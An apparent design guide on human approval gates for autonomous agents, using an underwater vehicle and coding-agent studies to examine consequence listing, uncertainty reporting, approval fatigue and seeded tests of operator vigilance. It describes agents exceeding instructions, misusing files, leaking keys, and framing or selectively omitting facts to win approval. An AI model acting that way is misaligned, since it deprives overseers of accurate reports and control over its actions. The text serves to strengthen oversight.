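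That approver still let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. An approver evidently needs the user's own words to judge what the user has authorised, which supports quoting those words in the ledger.

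A goal-change proposal still needs the agent's reasons, because the agent may have information the operator lacks. The underwater vehicle may propose a retreat because of something only it has heard, and a rebel agent may object to a goal on similar grounds. The screen should therefore show the agent's reasons, labelled as the agent's, below the independently computed consequences.

### Decide which consequences the screen must list

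*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four types: those that only calculate, those that read information, those that make a correctable change, and those that make a change nobody can undo. The designer of a gate can start from the last two. For the current goal and each alternative, the screen should list:

- every effect that nobody can undo
- anything the operator's instructions forbid or limit
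- the total time, battery and other resources used, including by changes the operator has already approved
- costs to people who will not see the proposal
- any omitted fact that would change which option looks best

If software can read the agent's model, the gate can automatically check for omitted facts that would change which option is best. It starts with the facts in the proposal, adds the omitted ones singly and in combination, and recalculates the best option each time. If a proposal mentions only the vessel, adding the current on the way to the safe point would reverse the result, so the gate would show that current. It should then show the current in the survey region too, because adding that as well reverses the result again.

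With *n* omitted facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a gate may only have time to check single facts and pairs. The gate also can't find a fact that is missing from the agent's model.

### Choose who computes them

Where possible, the account of consequences should come from a trial run. The command `make clean`, for example, may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how the programmers defined it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated container and shows a model approver what the command did. If the approver says yes, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

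On one set of tasks, 6.7 percent ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8 percent with each of six existing systems. Showing the approver observed effects reduced both harm and the number of harmless commands blocked, while showing predicted effects reduced only harm.

The underwater vehicle can't try a retreat and then undo it, so its operator has to rely on forecasts. A program on the support ship could estimate the delays from its own data on currents, and the vehicle would supply only what it alone had sensed. The program would take extra work to build, and it would repeat the vehicle's errors if it used the same faulty readings.

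The operator should also be able to ask, "what if you continued the survey?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method in which the planner treats such a question as a constraint and plans again. This lets the operator choose the comparison, and the agent doesn't have to guess what the operator believes. But if the agent's own planner produces the answer, errors in the agent's model can make the answer wrong.

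### Compare the forecast with the outcome

Some omissions come to light only after the action runs. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which, before an action runs, the approving party lists every lasting change it accepts. A separate mechanism then records what changed. The result is "exact" if the two lists match, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if the record may be incomplete. In their example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database also creates a notification. The result is "diverged", even though the software reports success. They warn that if the agent supplied either list, the check would amount to "self-attestation".

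A retreat will never match its forecast exactly, so the designer needs to set a tolerance for each figure. After the vehicle's retreat, the record might look like this:

| Consequence | Forecast | Outcome | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery used | 12% | 14% | Yes |
| Delay to the survey | 3 hours | 7 hours | No |
| Current on the way to the safe point | Not listed | Strong | No |

The investigator should then look in the vehicle's log. If the vehicle had measured the current before it sent the proposal, it had the fact and left it out. Otherwise, the designer needs to improve its sensors or its model. (This depends on the investigator having access to what the agent knew.)

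A single omission may be chance, so the organisation should look for a pattern. Suppose that after 40 approved retreats it has found 12 important consequences that the proposals didn't list, and 11 of them counted against retreating. If omissions were independent and equally likely to favour either side, the probability that at least 11 of the 12 would count against retreating is about three in a thousand.

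Such a pattern can arise even if the agent reports every downside it knows of, because a planner that picks the option with the smallest estimated downsides tends to pick options whose downsides it has underestimated. The operator should distrust the agent's forecasts whether or not it is hiding something, but the designer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

These comparisons cover only the options the vehicle carried out. After an approved retreat, nobody learns how long the survey would have taken. The organisation can check forecasts for continuing against cases in which the operator refused a retreat. But operators probably refuse when continuing looks safe, so those forecasts may be more accurate than the ones in approved proposals.

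## Check the account of uncertainty

If a proposal forecasts a three-hour delay, the operator also needs to know how sure the agent is of that forecast and what the forecast depends on. An agent can be unsure about several things, and a single confidence figure usually covers only one of them.

### Four things the agent may not know

| What is uncertain | For the underwater vehicle | What could reduce the uncertainty |
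|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation of events is right | The pings may come from a trawler | Listening for longer, or asking another ship to identify the vessel |
| How the plan will turn out | A strong current may slow the retreat | Newer measurements of the current |
| Whether the agent's model covers the situation | The vessel may be of a kind that no rule mentions | Comparing the conditions with those the designers tested |
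| Whether the agent has understood the operator's aims | The operator may want the survey finished today, even at some risk to the vehicle | Asking the operator |

The longer message about the pings gave a 70 percent chance that the vessel was hostile. That figure is only about what was happening, but a hurried operator could easily read it as the chance that retreating is right. The flight-planning tool hid a different uncertainty, about how the plan would turn out, by treating the weather forecast as certain.

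Whether the model covers the situation is the hardest uncertainty to quantify, because an agent calculates its probabilities within that model. During tests of goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle, low-level control software failed to determine the vehicle's motion correctly. The vehicle strayed far from its intended path, but the agent choosing its goals received no report of this and would have calculated any probability as if the vehicle were on course. A designer can at least make the agent report when conditions differ from those in its tests.

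### Status, reasoning and projections

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a guide to what an agent should show the people it works with. Situation awareness is the human-factors term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has a level for each:

1. Status: the agent's current state, goals and plans.
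2. Reasoning: why it chose them, and which constraints it considered.
3. Projections: what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain these predictions are.

The model attaches uncertainty mainly to projections, which is a weakness for an approval gate. A screen could give careful odds on how long a retreat will take and still list "hostile vessel" as a plain fact under status.

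Researchers have applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. An extended form of goal-driven autonomy controls it. The robot watches the soldiers, infers which plans they are following, and may change its own goal in response. For example, if soldiers on patrol start to retreat, the robot can infer that they have seen a threat and retreat too.

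The robot's display uses icons for its plan, its main motive and the predicted effect on its resources. One solid red block means low resource use, and a faint second block means that use could be moderate. If the robot is unsure exactly where a hazard is, a faint halo surrounds its icon.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant used four versions of this display while watching a virtual environment for threats. The first version showed only status, and the others added reasoning, then projections, then uncertainty. Participants answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Adding projections helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict what would happen next, but adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. They trusted the robot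 most when they saw projections without uncertainty, but the slight drop in trust when uncertainty was added was not statistically significant.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found that the fuller displays didn't increase workload and made no difference to perceived usability. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* gives the main lesson of the project's third and last study in its title. Participants in the display experiment monitored the robot but didn't have to approve its goals, so the results concern understanding and trust and don't show whether an operator would have refused a bad goal.

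### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested approval. College students managed several unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. The students had to weigh the commander's intent, incoming intelligence messages, and the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities before accepting Plan A or choosing Plan B.

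The agent's plan appeared alone, with its reasoning, or with its reasoning and statements of uncertainty such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports how often the students correctly accepted and correctly rejected the recommendation. These rates give the likelihood ratio of an approval:

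| What the display showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 45% | 1.7 |
| The plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 33% | 2.6 |
| The plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 4.7 |

If only 30 percent of the agent's plans were good, a plan that people accepted using the most basic display would have a 42 percent chance of being good. The chance would rise to 53 percent if the display added the agent's reasoning, and to 67 percent if it also added the agent's uncertainty. The statements of uncertainty had almost no effect on how often people accepted good plans, but they helped people reject bad ones without increasing response time or workload. People also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the most basic one.

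One possible reason is that a statement about fog gives people something specific to check. But the supporting information was always accurate, even when the agent's recommendation was wrong. An operator might not have that advantage if the agent chose which uncertainties to mention.

A follow-up by Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other projections. The agent told participants what it didn't know and what it had assumed. In one message, it said that the length of a search was uncertain and that it assumed the missing man would be found quickly. Participants again performed best when they saw the uncertainty, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond to the fuller displays.

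Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues report in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) that usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, even as performance improved. Stowers and Kasdaglis, again with colleagues, warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that showing uncertainty may also reduce trust. A designer who chose the display operators liked best could therefore reject the one that helped them most. However, Bhaskara points out that an early report of the follow-up gave no statistical tests for its performance results.

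More information about a recommendation can also do harm. In a study by Wright and colleagues, an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to a convoy's route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the age of the report, most of that benefit disappeared. An hour-old report of fog is ambiguous because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. In a second experiment, where participants could see information about both routes, the agent's reasons made little difference to how readily they accepted its recommendations.

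### Does the benefit hold up?

Later experiments have often confirmed that showing an agent's reasoning helps people accept good advice. They give much less support for the larger improvement that Mercado and colleagues found in rejecting bad advice.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that was right 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which environmental factors it had included, so a careful reader could spot a factor it had missed. With this display, participants decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the program more and accepted more good recommendations, but they did not reject more of the bad ones. Overall, they told good recommendations from bad ones more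 accurately, but they also became more inclined to agree with the program, as participants had in several earlier studies.

The same article cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The displays varied a great deal across the studies, so the average may hide designs that work, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its own display is one of them.

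Two plausible additions have not helped either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested messages that told people to slow down and check the display carefully whenever their trust in the program was inappropriate, but the messages did not make them more accurate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information to see, and these people did no better than those with a fixed display.

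### Calibrated confidence

An agent could also attach a probability to its recommendation. Its probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts:

P(event happens | agent states probability *p*) = *p*.

Suppose the underwater vehicle detects 100 vessels. It gives 50 of them a 90 percent chance of being hostile and the other 50 a 60 percent chance. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are hostile, the vehicle is calibrated. If only 35 of the first group are hostile, it is overconfident about them.

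Checking this takes many cases. If 7 of 10 vessels rated at 90 percent were hostile, the shortfall could easily be chance, since a calibrated agent would do that badly about 7 percent of the time. With 50 vessels rated the same way, 35 or fewer would be hostile by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are informative. In the example, 75 of the 100 vessels are hostile, so a vehicle that gave every vessel a 75 percent chance of being hostile would be calibrated too, but it would not help the operator tell which ones are hostile.

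The 2024 experiment used these percentages. About half of the participants saw each of the program's recommendations rated as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these ratings meant 90 and 60 percent. The ratings were correct, yet these participants were no more accurate overall than those who saw no ratings. When the rating was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of the bad recommendations but also more of the good ones, and they took longer to decide.

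This isn't very surprising, because someone who knows only that Plan A has a 60 percent chance of being better should still choose Plan A. The rating could improve decisions only by helping people check the right cases more effectively, and it didn't. By contrast, a rating did help in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots got advice about ice forming on their aircraft. The low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots did better by rejecting it. Some rejected it every time, even when it was correct.

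A probability is most useful to an operator when it could turn out either above or below the level that would change their mind.

The confidence a person reads in a language model's answer may not match the probability the model assigns to it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate.

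Models may also express too much confidence because of how developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but an operator can't tell from the wording alone whether "very likely" means 60 percent or 95. To find out, the organisation has to compare the agent's past statements about this kind of decision with what happened.

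### Calibrated about what?

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead if the agent chooses which events to give them for. Suppose the vehicle could truthfully report any of these:

- The vessel may pose some danger to the vehicle: 95 percent.
- The vessel is hostile: 70 percent.
- The vessel is hostile and will catch the vehicle if the survey continues: 5 percent.

Suppose also that a retreat would remove the danger but delay the survey by three hours, and that losing the vehicle would delay it by 30. Continuing would then delay the survey by an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 hours, which is less than three, so the vehicle should continue. An operator who saw only the 95 or the 70 percent could easily approve the retreat. A check of the vehicle's calibration would find nothing wrong, because it covers only the events the vehicle chose to report.

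An omitted probability can be a case of strategic silence, but here the operator may not realise that anything is missing, because the 70 percent looks like a measure of how dangerous it is to stay.

The choice of measure can have the same effect. The simulated disaster-relief mission that Aha describes uses a system called GRIM (Goal Reasoning with Information Measures). Two vehicles must search an airport and two office buildings for a local official. GRIM defines uncertainty as the length of the search path the vehicles have yet to cover. It limits how much uncertainty may remain at each point in time, predicts how fast each plan will reduce it, and reconsiders the plan or the goal when progress falls outside the expected range.

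This makes GRIM easy to follow, since an operator can see on one graph why it is changing its plan. But the length of the remaining path is only one possible measure of uncertainty. Suppose the airport needs 10 kilometres of searching and each of the two office buildings needs 5. The official has a 20 percent chance of being at the airport and a 40 percent chance of being at each building. Once the vehicles have searched the airport, GRIM's uncertainty has fallen by half, even though the official had only a 20 percent chance of being there. If the agent then proposed to drop the other two goals, it could truthfully report that half of the uncertainty was gone.

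The underwater vehicle's report that it has surveyed 60 percent of its region has the same weakness if the mines are most likely to be in the other 40 percent. GRIM's designers chose its measure, so the report can mislead even if the agent isn't trying to persuade. The operator should know what the measure counts and whether it reflects what they care about.

### What to require

Before the mission, the operator should choose which events the agent must give probabilities for. For the underwater vehicle, these might be losing the vehicle today and finishing the survey today. Each event needs a definition and a deadline, so somebody can check later whether it happened. "The vehicle stops responding before midnight" is much easier to check than "the vessel is a threat". As with the other figures on the menu, the agent should give each probability under both the current goal and the proposed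 one.

The proposal should also include the most likely rival explanation that would favour a different goal, with its probability. If the vehicle thinks it has heard a hostile patrol boat, the possibility of a hostile frigate doesn't help the operator, since both are reasons to retreat. An agent that stops at its first plausible explanation has to keep searching to meet this requirement. The agent should also reserve some probability for causes it hasn't thought of, although that figure will be a rough guess.

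Finally, the agent should name the fact that would change its recommendation. It can find one by varying its estimates until another option becomes better. Let *C* be the delay from retreating, *L* the delay from losing the vehicle, *r* the risk of loss after a retreat, and *p* the risk if the survey continues. Retreating is better when

*C* + *rL* < *pL*, so *p* > *r* + *C*/*L*.

With a three-hour retreat, a 30-hour loss and a 2 percent remaining risk, the vehicle should retreat only if *p* is above 12 percent. If it now estimates *p* at 15 percent, its proposal might read:

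> I propose that the vehicle retreat to the safe point, which would delay the survey by 3 hours. The chance of losing the vehicle today is 15 percent if it continues and 2 percent if it retreats. The chance of finishing the survey today is 80 percent if it continues and 35 percent if it retreats. There is a 70 percent chance that the pings come from a hostile vessel, a 25 percent chance that they come from a fishing boat, and a 5 percent chance that they come from something else. I assume that losing the vehicle would delay the survey by 30 hours. I would change this recommendation if the risk of losing the vehicle by continuing fell below 12 percent, which would happen if the vessel turned away.

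The operator can now see that the decision is close, and might ask the vehicle to wait a few minutes to find out whether the vessel turns. They can also correct the assumption. If a spare vehicle is already on the support ship and losing this one would mean losing only 15 hours, the threshold rises to 22 percent and the vehicle should continue.

Because extra information slowed people down in the follow-up to Mercado's experiment, a version for urgent decisions could show only the risk of loss under each option and the fact that would change the recommendation. The operator's list may also miss events that nobody foresaw at the briefing, so the agent should be free to add them, as long as the screen marks them as the agent's choice.

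## Test whether operators refuse bad proposals

An operator who gets a complete and honest proposal may still approve it without reading it. To find out how often this happens, an organisation has to give its operators bad proposals and count the refusals.

The approval rate is easier to get, but it says little. Suppose an agent makes 100 goal-change proposals, 93 good and 7 bad, and the operator approves 93 of them:

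| How the operator decides | Bad proposals approved | Approved changes that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the 7 bad ones | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 7 at random | 6.5 on average | 93% |
| Refuses 7 good ones | 7 | 92.5% |

All three operators have the same approval rate, but they differ in their miss rate, the share of bad proposals they approve. The miss rate is P(approve | bad) in the likelihood ratio.

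Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. This approval rate does not show whether users refused the right requests.

### A conflict in every descent

Human-factors researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether consent works as a safeguard. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in. The study also varied time pressure and display design.

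An earlier paper on the research, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, defines the kinds of conflict. The last column applies each one to the underwater vehicle:

| Kind of conflict | On the flight deck | For the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another constraint or a regulation | It proposes to retreat through a prohibited area |
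| Impossible goal | The clearance is to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft | It proposes a safe point beyond the range of its battery |
| Automation does less than expected | It carries out only part of the clearance | It retreats but does not report its position |
| Automation does more than expected | It also changes something the pilot did not mention | It retreats and deletes the rest of the survey plan |
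| Automation does it differently | It carries out the clearance in an undesirable way | It retreats on the surface, in view of the other vessel |

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at catching conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

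Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, so the old restrictions would no longer apply. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe the restrictions. The pilot sees the correct runway on the display and has no reason to check whether any restrictions are missing.

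Pilots in automated cockpits tend to check specific indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works fairly well when the automation fails to do something they are looking for, but badly when it does everything they expected and something else as well. An operator who approves a retreat will probably check that the vehicle is heading for the safe point, which will not reveal whether it has also deleted its survey plan.

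Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened one page of the flight computer missed an error they could have detected there, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. A log showing that an operator opened the details of a proposal is therefore weak evidence that they understood them.

Olson also reports that when an automated system loaded clearances directly into the aircraft's computers, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots responded late or tried to find a fault in the autopilot.

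Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were less likely than both newer and more experienced pilots to notice inappropriate behaviour by the automated system. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. Olson adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to misses. The finding about low trust is surprising, but a pilot can distrust a system in general without knowing which of its actions to check. An organisation shouldn't exempt experienced or sceptical operators from testing.

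### Approval fatigue

The pilots considered eight descents, whereas people who use software agents can face dozens of requests in one task. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many operators stop answering approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

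But experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's usage study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Operators who rarely refuse can therefore still be supervising actively. This strategy suits an agent that edits files while its user watches much better than a vehicle that dives out of radio contact as soon as the operator approves.

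In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, did not intend to read anything. But 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of requests they didn't expect. This extra scrutiny helps only if the operator can see what is surprising about a request, and the pilots' runway change looked entirely normal.

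*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found even less careful reading in its user study. Only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, and some involved both.

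One of their examples shows how little an approval request can convey. A user asked an agent to replace a word in a file. The request displayed a long line of code that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command, and that option could have covered later edits to other files.

These reports can't provide a miss rate. People rarely report a prompt that worked, and nobody knows how many requests the same users handled without trouble. Some harm also goes unnoticed, particularly when an agent leaks a password or key.

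Anthropic measured misses more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the model that approves actions in auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers therefore missed 86.4 percent. Even if they approved every harmless command, the likelihood ratio of their approval would be only 1/0.864, or about 1.16. If 30 percent of requests were good, an approved request would have a 33 percent chance of being good.

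### People who wrote their own rules

People who tire of answering requests could decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

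Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the participant the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

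| Who decided | Excessive actions approved when shown | Excessive actions carried out | Average prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 40% | 40% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the participant | 46% | 46% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 67% | 60% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Participants who wrote their own rules let through more excessive actions than any other group. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the agent proposed an action. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions carried out in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of 35 participants chose it.

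Some people also abandoned their earlier judgement. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" for an excessive action, but their own rules later sent that action to them for approval. They approved it in 24 of those cases. An operator who writes down a limit at a briefing may likewise drop it when the agent asks to exceed it.

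Yan can't say why approval was higher among people with rules. They saw an excessive action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category, and people who choose "ask" may be more inclined to approve. Some of the people with rules joined in a later round of recruitment without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The difference between using rules and approving every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between using rules and the model's review did not.

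An "excessive" action may also be harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Far fewer approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Participants reported high control in all three groups, so asking operators whether they feel in control is no substitute for testing them.

### Would fewer prompts help?

The case for fewer prompts is that operators have limited attention. Suppose an operator gets 100 requests a day, five of them bad, and can properly check only ten, approving the rest blindly. If the operator picks the ten at random, 4.5 bad requests get through on average.

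Now suppose a filter automatically approves 80 of the 100 requests, including one bad request. The operator checks half of the remaining 20 and catches two of the four bad ones. Three bad requests get through, fewer than before, even though the filter approved one of them. But if the filter sent the operator only five requests, including two bad ones, three would still get through and half of the operator's capacity would go unused. The filter should reduce the number of requests to about what the operator can check. It should go further only if it judges requests better than the operator does.

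Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its users because of results like the testers' 13.6 percent. The company also cites production data in which 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions led to serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users could choose between the modes, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

Other designs remove prompts without relying on a model's judgment. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* reuses an earlier consent only while the new request stays within the same bounds. This reuse covered 41.9 percent of the agent's tool calls. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The system still prompts the user before the agent reads something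 secret, because a leak can't be undone.

By contrast, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no model can reliably replace the user's judgement. A request may be ambiguous because the user never stated a preference, and a better model can't supply it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. They found that 15 of 21 commercial systems asked for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on a model alone to infer what the user wanted. Their survey dates from April 2026, before auto mode became a default.

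Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's study, people who got 10 prompts approved about as many excessive actions as those who got 18. However, 18 prompts in under three minutes may not be enough to tire anyone, so the study is a poor test of fatigue.

Goal changes are usually rarer than the actions that carry them out, and they matter more. A designer could therefore confine the agent to a set of routine actions that need no approval and require approval for every goal change. The designer can test whether this makes operators more alert by measuring the share of bad proposals they approve before and after adopting the design.

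### Run a seeded test

Airport security already tests people this way. Software occasionally projects the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. An organisation can do the same at an approval gate with seeded bad proposals, which it knows to be bad and inserts to see whether the operator refuses them:

1. **Define "bad".** For most gates, a bad proposal is one that is worse than the current goal. Two people who won't take the test should agree that each seed meets the definition, and that the operator has some way to discover it.
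2. **Cover different faults.** The five kinds of conflict from the pilots' study are a good start. Add proposals that leave out a better option, and make sure several seeds do more than the operator would expect.
3. **Let the agent write the message.** In a simulation, give the agent a poor goal or a false reading and have it present the proposal as it normally would. A seed in a tester's own style would be easy to recognise.
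4. **Write a second version with the same facts.** If the agent wrote that the survey is "60 percent complete", the other version could say that "40 percent of the region is unsurveyed". Assign the versions at random, and don't show the same operator both.
5. **Include good proposals too.** Without them, an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score.
6. **Make sure nothing runs.** If the operator approves a seed, the gate should block it and immediately tell them it was a test. Otherwise, they may plan around a retreat that isn't happening.
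7. **Record the reason for each refusal.** An operator who refuses a retreat because they dislike the safe point hasn't noticed that the vehicle would also delete its survey plan.

Suppose the organisation tests 60 bad and 60 good proposals in each version and gets these results:

| Version | Bad approved (misses) | Good refused (false refusals) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual wording | 24 of 60 (40%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 2.4 |
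| Neutral wording | 9 of 60 (15%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6.0 |

If 30 percent of proposals are good, an approved proposal has a 50 percent chance of being good when operators read the agent's wording and a 72 percent chance when they read the neutral wording. Both versions state the same facts, so the difference shows how much the agent's framing affects the operator's judgement. Operators also refuse twice as many good proposals when they read the neutral version. The organisation would have to decide whether to accept those extra refusals by comparing the harm of refusing a good change with the harm of approving a bad one.

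### How many seeds are enough?

An operator who refuses all 30 seeded bad proposals could still have a miss rate above zero. If the rate were 9.5 percent, the chance of refusing all 30 would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5 percent. The result therefore rules out miss rates above 9.5 percent only at 95 percent confidence.

In general, if an operator misses none of *n* seeds, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at that confidence is

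1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. The limit rises quickly if there are any misses:

| Seeded bad proposals | Limit with no misses | Limit with 1 miss | Limit with 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

If operators approve 9.5 percent of bad proposals and 90 percent of good ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval is about 9.5. If 30 percent of the proposals they review are good, an approved one would then have an 80 percent chance of being good. A perfect score on 30 seeded bad proposals can't support a stronger claim than this.

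Comparing two versions takes more planted bad proposals. The organisation needs about 200 in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10 and 20 percent.

A goal-reasoning agent may not make enough proposals for this. If an operator sees ten a week and one in ten is a seed, collecting 30 seeds takes 30 weeks. The organisation can run most of the tests in a simulator and use occasional live seeds to check that operators behave similarly at work. It can also pool results across operators, but if 30 operators each catch one seed, the result applies only to the group. One of them might miss nearly every bad proposal and have caught that seed by luck.

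The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent. Thirty variations on a harmless trawler that sounds hostile may be little more than one test, because an operator who spots the first will probably spot the rest.

### Why real misses may be more common

Operators who know that a test is running will read more carefully. The organisation should tell them that it seeds test proposals throughout the year, but not when. It should also keep individual scores out of their performance reviews, or they may protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful. That would lower the miss rate and increase false refusals.

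Frequent seeds can also make operators better at spotting bad proposals than they would normally be. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, a far higher proportion than most operators will see. If real bad proposals are rare, a test in which half the proposals are bad will probably make operators look better than they are. Live seeds should be rare enough to preserve normal conditions, even though results will take longer.

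Seeds may also be easier to catch than real failures, because testers can only invent faults they have thought of, and operators may have thought of the same ones. Better seeds come from proposals that operators approved and later regretted, with the names and figures changed. Incident reports from elsewhere can suggest others. Zhong and colleagues attribute 76 of their reports to an agent that pursued the wrong goal and 50 to one that went beyond the scope of its task. Before the test, someone who knows the work should try to pick out the seeds from a mix of seeded and real proposals. If they can, the operators probably can too.

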